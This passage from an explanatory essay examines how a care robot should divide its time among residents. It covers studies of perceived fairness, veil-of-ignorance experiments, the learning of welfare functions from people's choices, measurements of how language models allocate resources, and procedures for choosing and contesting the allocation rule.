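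In simulations of the game with Nao, the score fell quickly during biased help and recovered only weakly. A one-sided run is strong evidence of bias because it is unlikely to happen by chance. If a robot tossed a coin to decide which of two players to help, the chance of it helping one particular player all ten times would be 1 in 1,024, while the chance of it helping each player five times would be about 1 in 4.

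A simpler version with the care home residents shows how slow the recovery can be. Suppose Ben initially thinks the robot is equally likely to treat him and Ana alike or to pick her 70% of the time. After five visits in a row to Ana, favoritism is about 5.4 times as likely as equal treatment. Each later pair of visits, one to Ana and one to Ben, multiplies these odds by only 0.84. Removing the added suspicion therefore takes 20 evenly divided visits, or four visits in a row to Ben.

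The model assumes that each act of help is worth the same to either player, so unequal help is a sign of unequal concern. That inference can fail when people benefit at different rates. A utilitarian robot gives everyone's benefit the same weight and spends all 66 minutes with Ana, but if Ben judged by the minutes alone, he would conclude that it cared only about her. He would think a leximin robot favored Cora, because it spends 36 minutes with her. A robot that optimizes Nash welfare would arouse the least suspicion because it gives everyone equal time. This practical advantage would shrink if Ben knew how much the others benefited.

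Ahmad and Fukuchi compared the model only with the general pattern of the earlier ratings. They also built in the assumption that equal concern seems fairest, so the model isn't evidence that people think so.

### When less attention becomes exclusion

Guaranteeing everyone a minimum share of a robot's help raises the question of how large that minimum should be. In *Beyond Attention*, Arlinghaus, Ashok and colleagues (2025) looked for the point at which people who get less of a robot's attention begin to feel excluded. In Germany, 35 international students practiced job interviews in groups of five with Ameca, a humanoid robot. Ameca asked eight questions, using its gaze-tracking program to choose who would answer each one. The researchers recorded each student's share of the robot's questions and responses, rather than assigning it, and then asked how ignored the student had felt.

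Students who received less attention felt more excluded, and the feeling increased more steeply once their share fell below about 11%, roughly half of an equal share (20%). In the care home, half an equal share is 11 minutes.

Setting a floor at 11 minutes for that reason would be risky. One question out of eight is 12.5%, so the turning point may mostly separate students who got a question from those who got none. The group was small, and the threshold could differ for ten people or for a robot that brings meals. The study better supports the general idea of a floor, since being almost completely ignored seemed to hurt more than getting somewhat less than others.

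A student's position in the row was the only significant predictor of how much attention they got; age, gender, height and knowledge of German were not significant. Nobody had intended to neglect the students at one end. Arlinghaus and colleagues propose that the robot should always address whoever has had the least attention, breaking ties at random. This rule, which applies maximin to turns, would give every student about the same number of questions, but not more practice to a student who needed more to reach the same level.

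### What a direct comparison would need

None of these experiments compares a robot that maximizes the sum of benefits with one that maximizes their product (Nash welfare) and one that follows leximin. They mostly compare equal with unequal shares, and when recipients benefit equally from each turn, Nash welfare and leximin both lead to equal shares. Researchers would need recipients who benefit at different rates to tell Nash welfare and leximin apart.

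Researchers could study these reactions with a game in which a robot's help earns one player three points a second, another two and another one. They could compare robots that divide 66 seconds as 66, 0 and 0, as 22 each, or as 12, 18 and 36, the leximin division, which gives every player 36 points. Each player would need to keep their own points, because with a shared score nobody directly loses by getting less help. Some players should know everyone's rates and others should not, since the leximin division may look like favoritism to a player who sees only the seconds. Players could also swap rates between rounds, which would show whether people object to a rule itself or only to doing badly under it.

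Such an experiment could establish which robot people consider fairest, but a designer would still have to decide how much their opinion should matter.

### Perceived fairness as evidence

One view is that ratings are evidence about which division is fair. Recipients know things a robot can't measure, such as how humiliating it is to wait while somebody else gets help. If nearly everyone rejects an objective after living with it and understanding it, its designers may well have overlooked a fault.

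But the ratings in these experiments also changed for reasons unrelated to whether a division is fair. Players who got 90% of the Tetris blocks by luck were content, though they had no better claim to them than their partners. Players who expected bias objected to it less clearly. If ratings were reliable evidence of fairness, a manufacturer could make a robot's behavior fairer by warning residents to expect very little. Sen raised this problem about people who have learned to accept deprivation, and it is most serious for residents with the strongest claim to more help.

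Ratings deserve more trust when self-interest can't explain them, as when people call a division unfair even though they gain from it. Observers are less biased than participants because they have nothing at stake, but they may not know what a participant would mind. People could also judge a rule from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing which person they would be, which would remove much of the bias.

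### Perceived fairness as a benefit

Another view is that feeling unfairly treated is a harm, whether or not the feeling is justified. If Cora is miserable because the robot ignores her, her misery lowers her utility just as pain or boredom would. *Dynamic Fairness Perceptions in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) cites many experiments in which people cared enough about fairness to give up personal gains for it. In the interviews with Ameca, some students said they would take a poor position in a second round so that others could get more attention.

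Including these feelings could change what a utilitarian robot does. Suppose equal time would upset nobody. With the original rates, giving Ana the whole afternoon produces 66 more units than dividing it equally, so the robot would switch to equal time only if Ben's and Cora's distress reduced the total by more than 66 units. If benefit grows with the square root of the minutes, the utilitarian division of 33, 22 and 11 minutes produces only about half a unit more than equal time, so even mild resentment could make the robot switch.

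Still, a fairness rating is a poor measure of this harm. People may give up money for fairness because they think it is right, without being any happier. Cora might rate the robot 2 out of 5 because she thinks it treated Ben unfairly, while enjoying her own afternoon. If the robot treated that rating as a loss to her and then maximized Nash welfare or followed leximin, it would give her extra time because she had objected on Ben's behalf. It would be better to ask residents directly about distress, or to record whether their moods worsen and whether they stop taking part.

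Counting feelings also rewards people who resent the help others get. If Ana were upset whenever the robot visited anyone else, and the robot counted her distress, it would visit the others less. Residents would have a reason to exaggerate their grievances. A designer could ignore distress about other people receiving a reasonable share, but that requires a standard of reasonableness that doesn't depend on anyone's feelings.

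### Fairness that nobody notices

In the study of Ameca, a lack of attention seemed to harm people mainly by making them feel excluded. Once Arlinghaus and colleagues accounted for that feeling, they found no significant direct effect of attention on mood or on people's sense of being recognized. A robot that aimed only to avoid such feelings could succeed by hiding how much time it spent with everyone else.

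Many people would say that an unfair division remains unfair even if nobody notices it. A resident with dementia who doesn't notice that the robot never comes has as strong a claim to its help as a resident who complains. On this view, perceived fairness neither proves that a division is fair nor makes it fair, so a designer has to justify the robot's objective by other arguments.

A designer can accept this and still count distress as one harm among others. When Ben says the robot treats him unfairly, staff should find out whether he is upset, whether he is getting less help than the chosen objective requires, and whether the objective neglects people like him, because each problem needs a different remedy. Staff should also check the robot's records on residents who never complain, since someone who expects no help may rate the robot highly even when they get too little.

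## Who should choose the rule, and what people choose

A designer with a good argument for an objective may still lack the authority to impose it. Whoever sets the objective decides whether Ana gets 66 minutes or 12, and the residents have to live with the result. In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) argue that developers shouldn't choose an AI's values based on their own moral beliefs. Even a carefully developed theory such as utilitarianism may have little support among the people it affects.

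The alternative is to let the people served choose the rule, either directly or through a body that answers to them, such as a committee of residents, relatives and staff. People may see a division as fairer simply because they took part in making it. Hosseini, Kavner and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Theory and Perception in Fair Division*, cite one study in which people thought divisions they had reached by discussion were fairer than those computed by the website Spliddit. In another study they cite, people thought a computed division was fairer when they were allowed to change it, but not when it was explained to them.

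But people who know how a rule will affect them can choose it out of self-interest. Ana does best under the utilitarian objective, Ben under Nash welfare and Cora under leximin. Weidinger and colleagues therefore tested which rule people choose behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, before they know their own position.

### Five experiments behind the veil

Weidinger and colleagues recruited 2,508 people online. Each joined a group of four players who harvested trees for a bonus, in fields that ranged from sparse to dense. The other three players were computer programs, although participants in four of the five studies thought they were people. An AI assistant also harvested trees for the group, and the participant chose whether its principle would be to help the players most disadvantaged at the start of the round or to collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping players in the denser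 fields. Some participants chose before learning which field was theirs, and others already knew.

| Study | Version | People recruited | Odds ratio for choosing to help the most disadvantaged | Odds ratio for keeping a choice that had become costly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic game | 239 | 9.3 | 8.6 |
| 2 | Larger repeat | 890 | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| 3 | Played in real time | 891 | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| 4 | Participants knew the other players were programs | 253 | 4.5 | Not significant |
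| 5 | Neutral labels for the principles | 235 | Not significant | Not significant |

The odds of a choice are the chance that someone makes it divided by the chance that they don't. Each odds ratio here is the odds for people behind the veil divided by the odds for people who knew their field. A ratio of 2.6 would raise support for helping the most disadvantaged from 50% to 72%, for example. The odds ratio of 9.3 is very imprecise (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 37.6), so the two large studies are a better guide to the size of the effect.

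In the fifth study, participants saw the same charts of who would get how many trees, but the researchers called the principles only "Principle A" and "Principle B". The veil made no significant difference (p = 0.21). Gabriel and McKee (2023) overstate the result in *How can we build human values into AI?*, where they write that the pattern held in all five versions. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that people need a description in words to start thinking about the moral question. Alternatively, the word "disadvantaged" may have pushed people toward one answer. In either case, a care home that asks residents to choose a rule could change the result by changing how it describes the options.

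To see whether people stood by their choices, the researchers assigned them a new field after the game and asked which principle they would want in another round. Some participants had benefited from their principle in the game but would not benefit from it in the new field. Among these participants in the second study, 66% of those who had chosen behind the veil to help the most disadvantaged chose that principle again, compared with 30% of those who had chosen it knowing their field. The veil didn't make people more likely to stick with collecting as many trees as possible, which 29% did after choosing it behind the veil and 33% did after choosing it knowing their field. The extra round was hypothetical, so nobody had to give up money to be consistent.

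Harsanyi would have expected people behind the veil to maximize the total. People who chose otherwise don't seem to have done so mainly to protect themselves against a bad field. In the first study, attitudes to risk accounted for only 6.5% of the variation in choices behind the veil, and political orientation for 2.5% or less. Whether people mentioned fairness, equality or equitability when explaining their choice accounted for 51%, but they gave their explanations after choosing, and anyone who has just chosen to help the disadvantaged is likely to call it fair. The low figure for risk is better evidence about people's motives, though a short questionnaire may measure attitudes to risk poorly.

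### A floor as the missing option

Participants had only two principles to choose from, so the experiments can't show what people think of Nash welfare or a guaranteed minimum. Suppose the care home's residents could vote only for the utilitarian objective, which would give them 66, 0 and 0 minutes, or leximin, which would give them 12, 18 and 36. Someone who wanted everybody to have at least 11 minutes, and otherwise the largest possible total, would vote for leximin because only leximin meets that minimum, even though they would prefer a different rule.

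Earlier experiments suggest that many people want a floor. In work published in 1987 and 1992, Norman Frohlich, Joe Oppenheimer and colleagues asked groups to choose principles for distributing income without knowing their own place in the distribution. Most groups chose to maximize average income while guaranteeing everyone a minimum. Both results could be true of the same people, who might help the worst-off when the only alternative is to maximize the total, but prefer a floor when that is an option. A group that chooses a floor must still agree on its level.

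Weidinger and colleagues recommend testing such mixed principles, along with "provide equal benefits to everyone" and "spend equal time assisting everyone". In the care home, leximin gives everyone equal benefits and Nash welfare gives everyone equal time, so the experiment would help to choose between them. It would also need different participants, because the original ones were internet users in the United Kingdom who had completed at least 200 online studies, and probably few of them had depended on a robot's help.

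### Which shares people accept

Hosseini and colleagues studied which formal standards of fair division people recognize as fair. They showed 150 people ways of dividing a treasure of ten items among four pirates. Each participant played one of the pirates and judged that pirate's share. Some divisions were envy-free, meaning no pirate preferred another's share. Others were proportional, meaning every pirate got at least a quarter of the treasure's value by their own valuation. The rest met weaker standards, such as envy-freeness up to one good, which maximizing Nash welfare guarantees.

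Participants accepted envy-free and proportional shares most often. In three of the four conditions that compared envy-free shares with shares that were envy-free only up to one good, they accepted the envy-free shares significantly more often. This slightly weakens the case for Nash welfare when a robot hands out whole items, although a fully envy-free division may not exist.

The study supports Nash welfare more clearly when the robot is dividing minutes. Each resident values all 66 minutes three times as much as 22, so equal time is the only proportional division of the whole afternoon, as well as the only envy-free one. But no pirate in the study needed the treasure more than another, so it gives little evidence about whether Cora should get extra time for her deafness.

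The answers also depended on the question. Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the same data in *Fair Like Us?* and found an acceptance rate of 73% when people said whether their share was acceptable. The rate was 31% when people could swap their share for another pirate's and the researchers counted keeping it as acceptance. Evidently, many people who call a share acceptable would still take a better one.

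### Inferring a rule from choices

A study cited by Hosseini and colleagues found that people may favor one principle in the abstract and another in a concrete example. A designer could therefore collect people's concrete choices instead of asking about principles, and work out which welfare function fits those choices. *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues, 2024) shows how to do this for the power means, a family of welfare functions in which the number *p* sets how much priority the worse-off get.

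Suppose a nurse prefers equal time, with utilities of 66, 44 and 22, to equal benefits of 36 each. The power mean of 66, 44 and 22 rises with *p* and equals 36 at *p* = −1, so the nurse's *p* must be above −1. If the nurse also prefers equal time to a division with utilities of 99, 44 and 11, *p* must be below about 0.33. Every value in that range fits both choices, including *p* = 0, which is Nash welfare, and more comparisons would narrow the range.

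The nurse may also care more about some residents than others. The method can estimate a weight for each person as well as *p*, but this takes far more data. If the weights are known, the number of comparisons needed grows with the logarithm of the number of people, so going from 10 people to 1,000 roughly triples it. If the method must also estimate the weights, the same increase multiplies it by about 300. If a quarter of the nurse's answers are wrong at random, the method needs about four times as many comparisons.

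Pardeshi and colleagues tested their method with the estimated utilities of 18 people and organizations involved in distributing donated food. They simulated the choices by picking a value of *p* and adding random errors. With more data and fewer errors, the method's estimates generally came closer to the value they had picked. The method can recover a rule from choices that follow one, but nobody has yet used it to find the rule behind a real person's decisions.

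It also assumes that the utilities are known and that the decision maker follows some power mean, and both assumptions can fail. For example, the nurse's real rule might be to guarantee everyone 11 minutes and then maximize the total. The nurse would then prefer 44, 11 and 11 minutes to equal time, and a program that assumed a power mean would infer that *p* is above about 0.49. If Cora's gain later fell to 0.01 units a minute, a robot using the inferred rule would give her at most ten seconds, while the nurse would still give her 11 minutes.

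Weidinger and colleagues prefer to have people choose principles directly, partly because the public can debate a principle more easily than a large collection of individual choices. Past choices may also reflect haste or prejudice, which a robot learning from them would imitate. A sensible compromise is to infer a rule from past choices, show the nurse what the robot would do under that rule in unusual cases, and ask whether that is what the nurse meant.

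### What language models do when nobody gives them a rule

Some robots now run on large language models, programs that are trained on huge amounts of text and can hold conversations and plan actions. Such a robot can start work even if no one has chosen a welfare function, but it still has to decide whom to help first. Researchers have begun to measure how language models divide resources, and the results differ.

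In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 20 models assign tasks to 12 smaller language models, treating each task as a work opportunity that benefits its recipient. Some recipients completed many more tasks for their cost than others. In the table, equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, so a score of 1 means every recipient got the same number of tasks.

| Who assigned the tasks | Equality | Successes relative to cost |
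|---|---|---|
| Rule: whoever has had the fewest tasks | 0.96 | 38.9 |
| Rule: a random recipient | 0.82 | 33.8 |
| Rule: a recipient with one of the best records so far | 0.25 | 122.2 |
| Kimi-K2, the most equal model | 0.64 | 47.6 |
| Hunyuan-TurboS, the most efficient model | 0.45 | 69.5 |
| GPT-5-High | 0.42 | 44.3 |

All 20 models divided the tasks less equally than random choice did. Shi and colleagues call this a strong utilitarian tendency, but even the most efficient model achieved little more than half the return of a simple rule that favored recipients with good records. Some models relied too heavily on the initial ratings, even when results were disappointing. The preferences were also easy to shift. Limiting a model to one sentence of reasoning made the shares less equal, while threatening it with penalties for inequality raised the equality score by an average of 0.08.

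In that experiment, the recipients were programs and the work was answering questions, so it was natural to favor the best performers. But models have also tolerated inequality when dividing goods among people. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, asked four models from 2024 for the fairest division in problems that people had already answered. In one problem, about a third of the people gave everyone exactly the same benefit. GPT-4o did so once in 100 attempts, and the other three models never did. When the models only had to choose from a short list of divisions, however, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet usually picked the equal one.

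Models favored equality in medical decisions. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* reports that all 11 models tested in 2026 chose justice more often than the other three principles of medical ethics. They mostly interpreted justice as equal distribution, and less often as giving more to those in greater need. The models in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) judged moral responsibility about as accurately as people do, but would not let responsibility affect who received scarce medical resources.

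The task and the wording therefore seem to matter a great deal. Han and colleagues found the same when models judged their own shares. In the three models whose reasoning the researchers could examine, the models often checked for proportionality or envy when asked whether a share was acceptable, but mostly considered their own gain when offered a swap. So a care robot might favor Ana if its instructions describe exercises to complete, and divide its time equally if they describe patients with equal claims, though none of these experiments tested a robot.

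Someone has to decide which objective the model should optimize, because telling it to be fair is not enough. Cookson, Ebadian and Shah (2026), in *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models*, found that several models, when told to be fair, raised collective welfare rather than equalizing benefits. Stating the objective mathematically and leaving out the word "fairness" worked best, because the word brought in other notions of fairness that the models had learned.

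### An approved menu and a way to object

*Designing for Disagreement* (Ng, 2026) proposes dividing up the choice of rule. The organization that deploys the robot approves a short menu of priority rules and excludes discriminatory ones. Authorized staff choose a rule from the menu for a particular shift or place. The people served can't change the rule on the spot, but when the robot makes them wait, it tells them which rule is active, and they can contest that decision.

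Ng's example is a guide robot in a busy passage between a train station and a shopping mall. The station has approved three rules: serve the most urgent request first, follow the order of the queue, or give priority to vulnerable people. Staff choose the urgency rule for the shift. A tourist asks for directions just as a distressed person reports a lost wallet. The robot turns to the distressed person and tells the tourist that urgent needs come first and that it will return to them next. If the tourist objects, the robot gives a short explanation and can pass the complaint to staff. It also records the rule, the delay and the complaint for review.

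Ng rejects letting users set the rule because people in a hurry might pressure one another or choose conflicting settings. In the care home, the loudest resident could get their way every afternoon. A hidden default would be no better, because it would favor someone without anyone knowing.

The proposal leaves much of the choice of objective open. "Urgent needs first" settles the case of the lost wallet, but it doesn't determine how to divide an afternoon of exercises when nobody's need is urgent. A care home would have to put more precise rules on its menu, such as equal time with a minimum for everyone. The right to object also helps only people who can use it. Ng acknowledges that some groups may find it harder to contest decisions. A resident with dementia, for example, would need a relative or staff member to object for them.

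Nobody has tested the design. Ng suggests comparing a hidden rule, a stated rule, and a stated rule with a way to object. The comparison would show whether people understand the rule, consider the process legitimate, and manage to complain when they are in a hurry. Researchers would also have to check whether complaints ever lead an organization to change its menu.

### How to count votes on the rule

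A skeptic can object that using a procedure to choose the rule only raises the same question again. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cora vote on the three main objectives, knowing how quickly each of them benefits, and each votes for a different one. Someone then has to decide how to combine their preferences, and each method selects the objective that combines utilities in the same way. Adding up the utilities they expect selects the utilitarian objective, giving priority to whoever would be worst off selects leximin, and multiplying the utilities selects Nash welfare.

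Ordinary voting has the same problem, because the result depends on which kind of resident is more common. When the residents vote between two objectives at a time, Nash welfare wins, because Ben and Cora prefer it to the utilitarian objective and Ana and Ben prefer it to leximin. But if Ben gained only 1 unit a minute, as Cora does, he and Cora would each get 28.3 units under leximin and 22 under Nash welfare, so they would outvote Ana and choose leximin. Researchers who compare voting systems face the same choice. *Optimal Voting* (2026) assesses the systems by the power mean of the voters' utilities, so anyone using its method to find the best one must first choose a value of *p*.

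A defender of procedures can reply that a designer who sets the objective alone is also using a procedure, one in which only the designer votes. Nobody can avoid choosing some procedure, and people who disagree about leximin may still agree on how to choose a rule. For instance, they may all accept that the residents should have a say and that no majority should be able to vote away Cora's minimum. They can also agree to review the rule after six months, because a rule that seemed fair when they chose it may turn out to neglect somebody.

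This reply depends on people finding such common ground. If Ana rejects any guaranteed minimum and Cora won't accept a vote without one, they disagree about the procedure for the same reason they disagree about the rule. A care home can make agreement easier by settling the rule for a new activity before anyone has tried it. If the robot is about to start teaching painting, for example, neither Ana nor Cora knows who will benefit most from its help, so both would choose behind something close to a real veil of ignorance.
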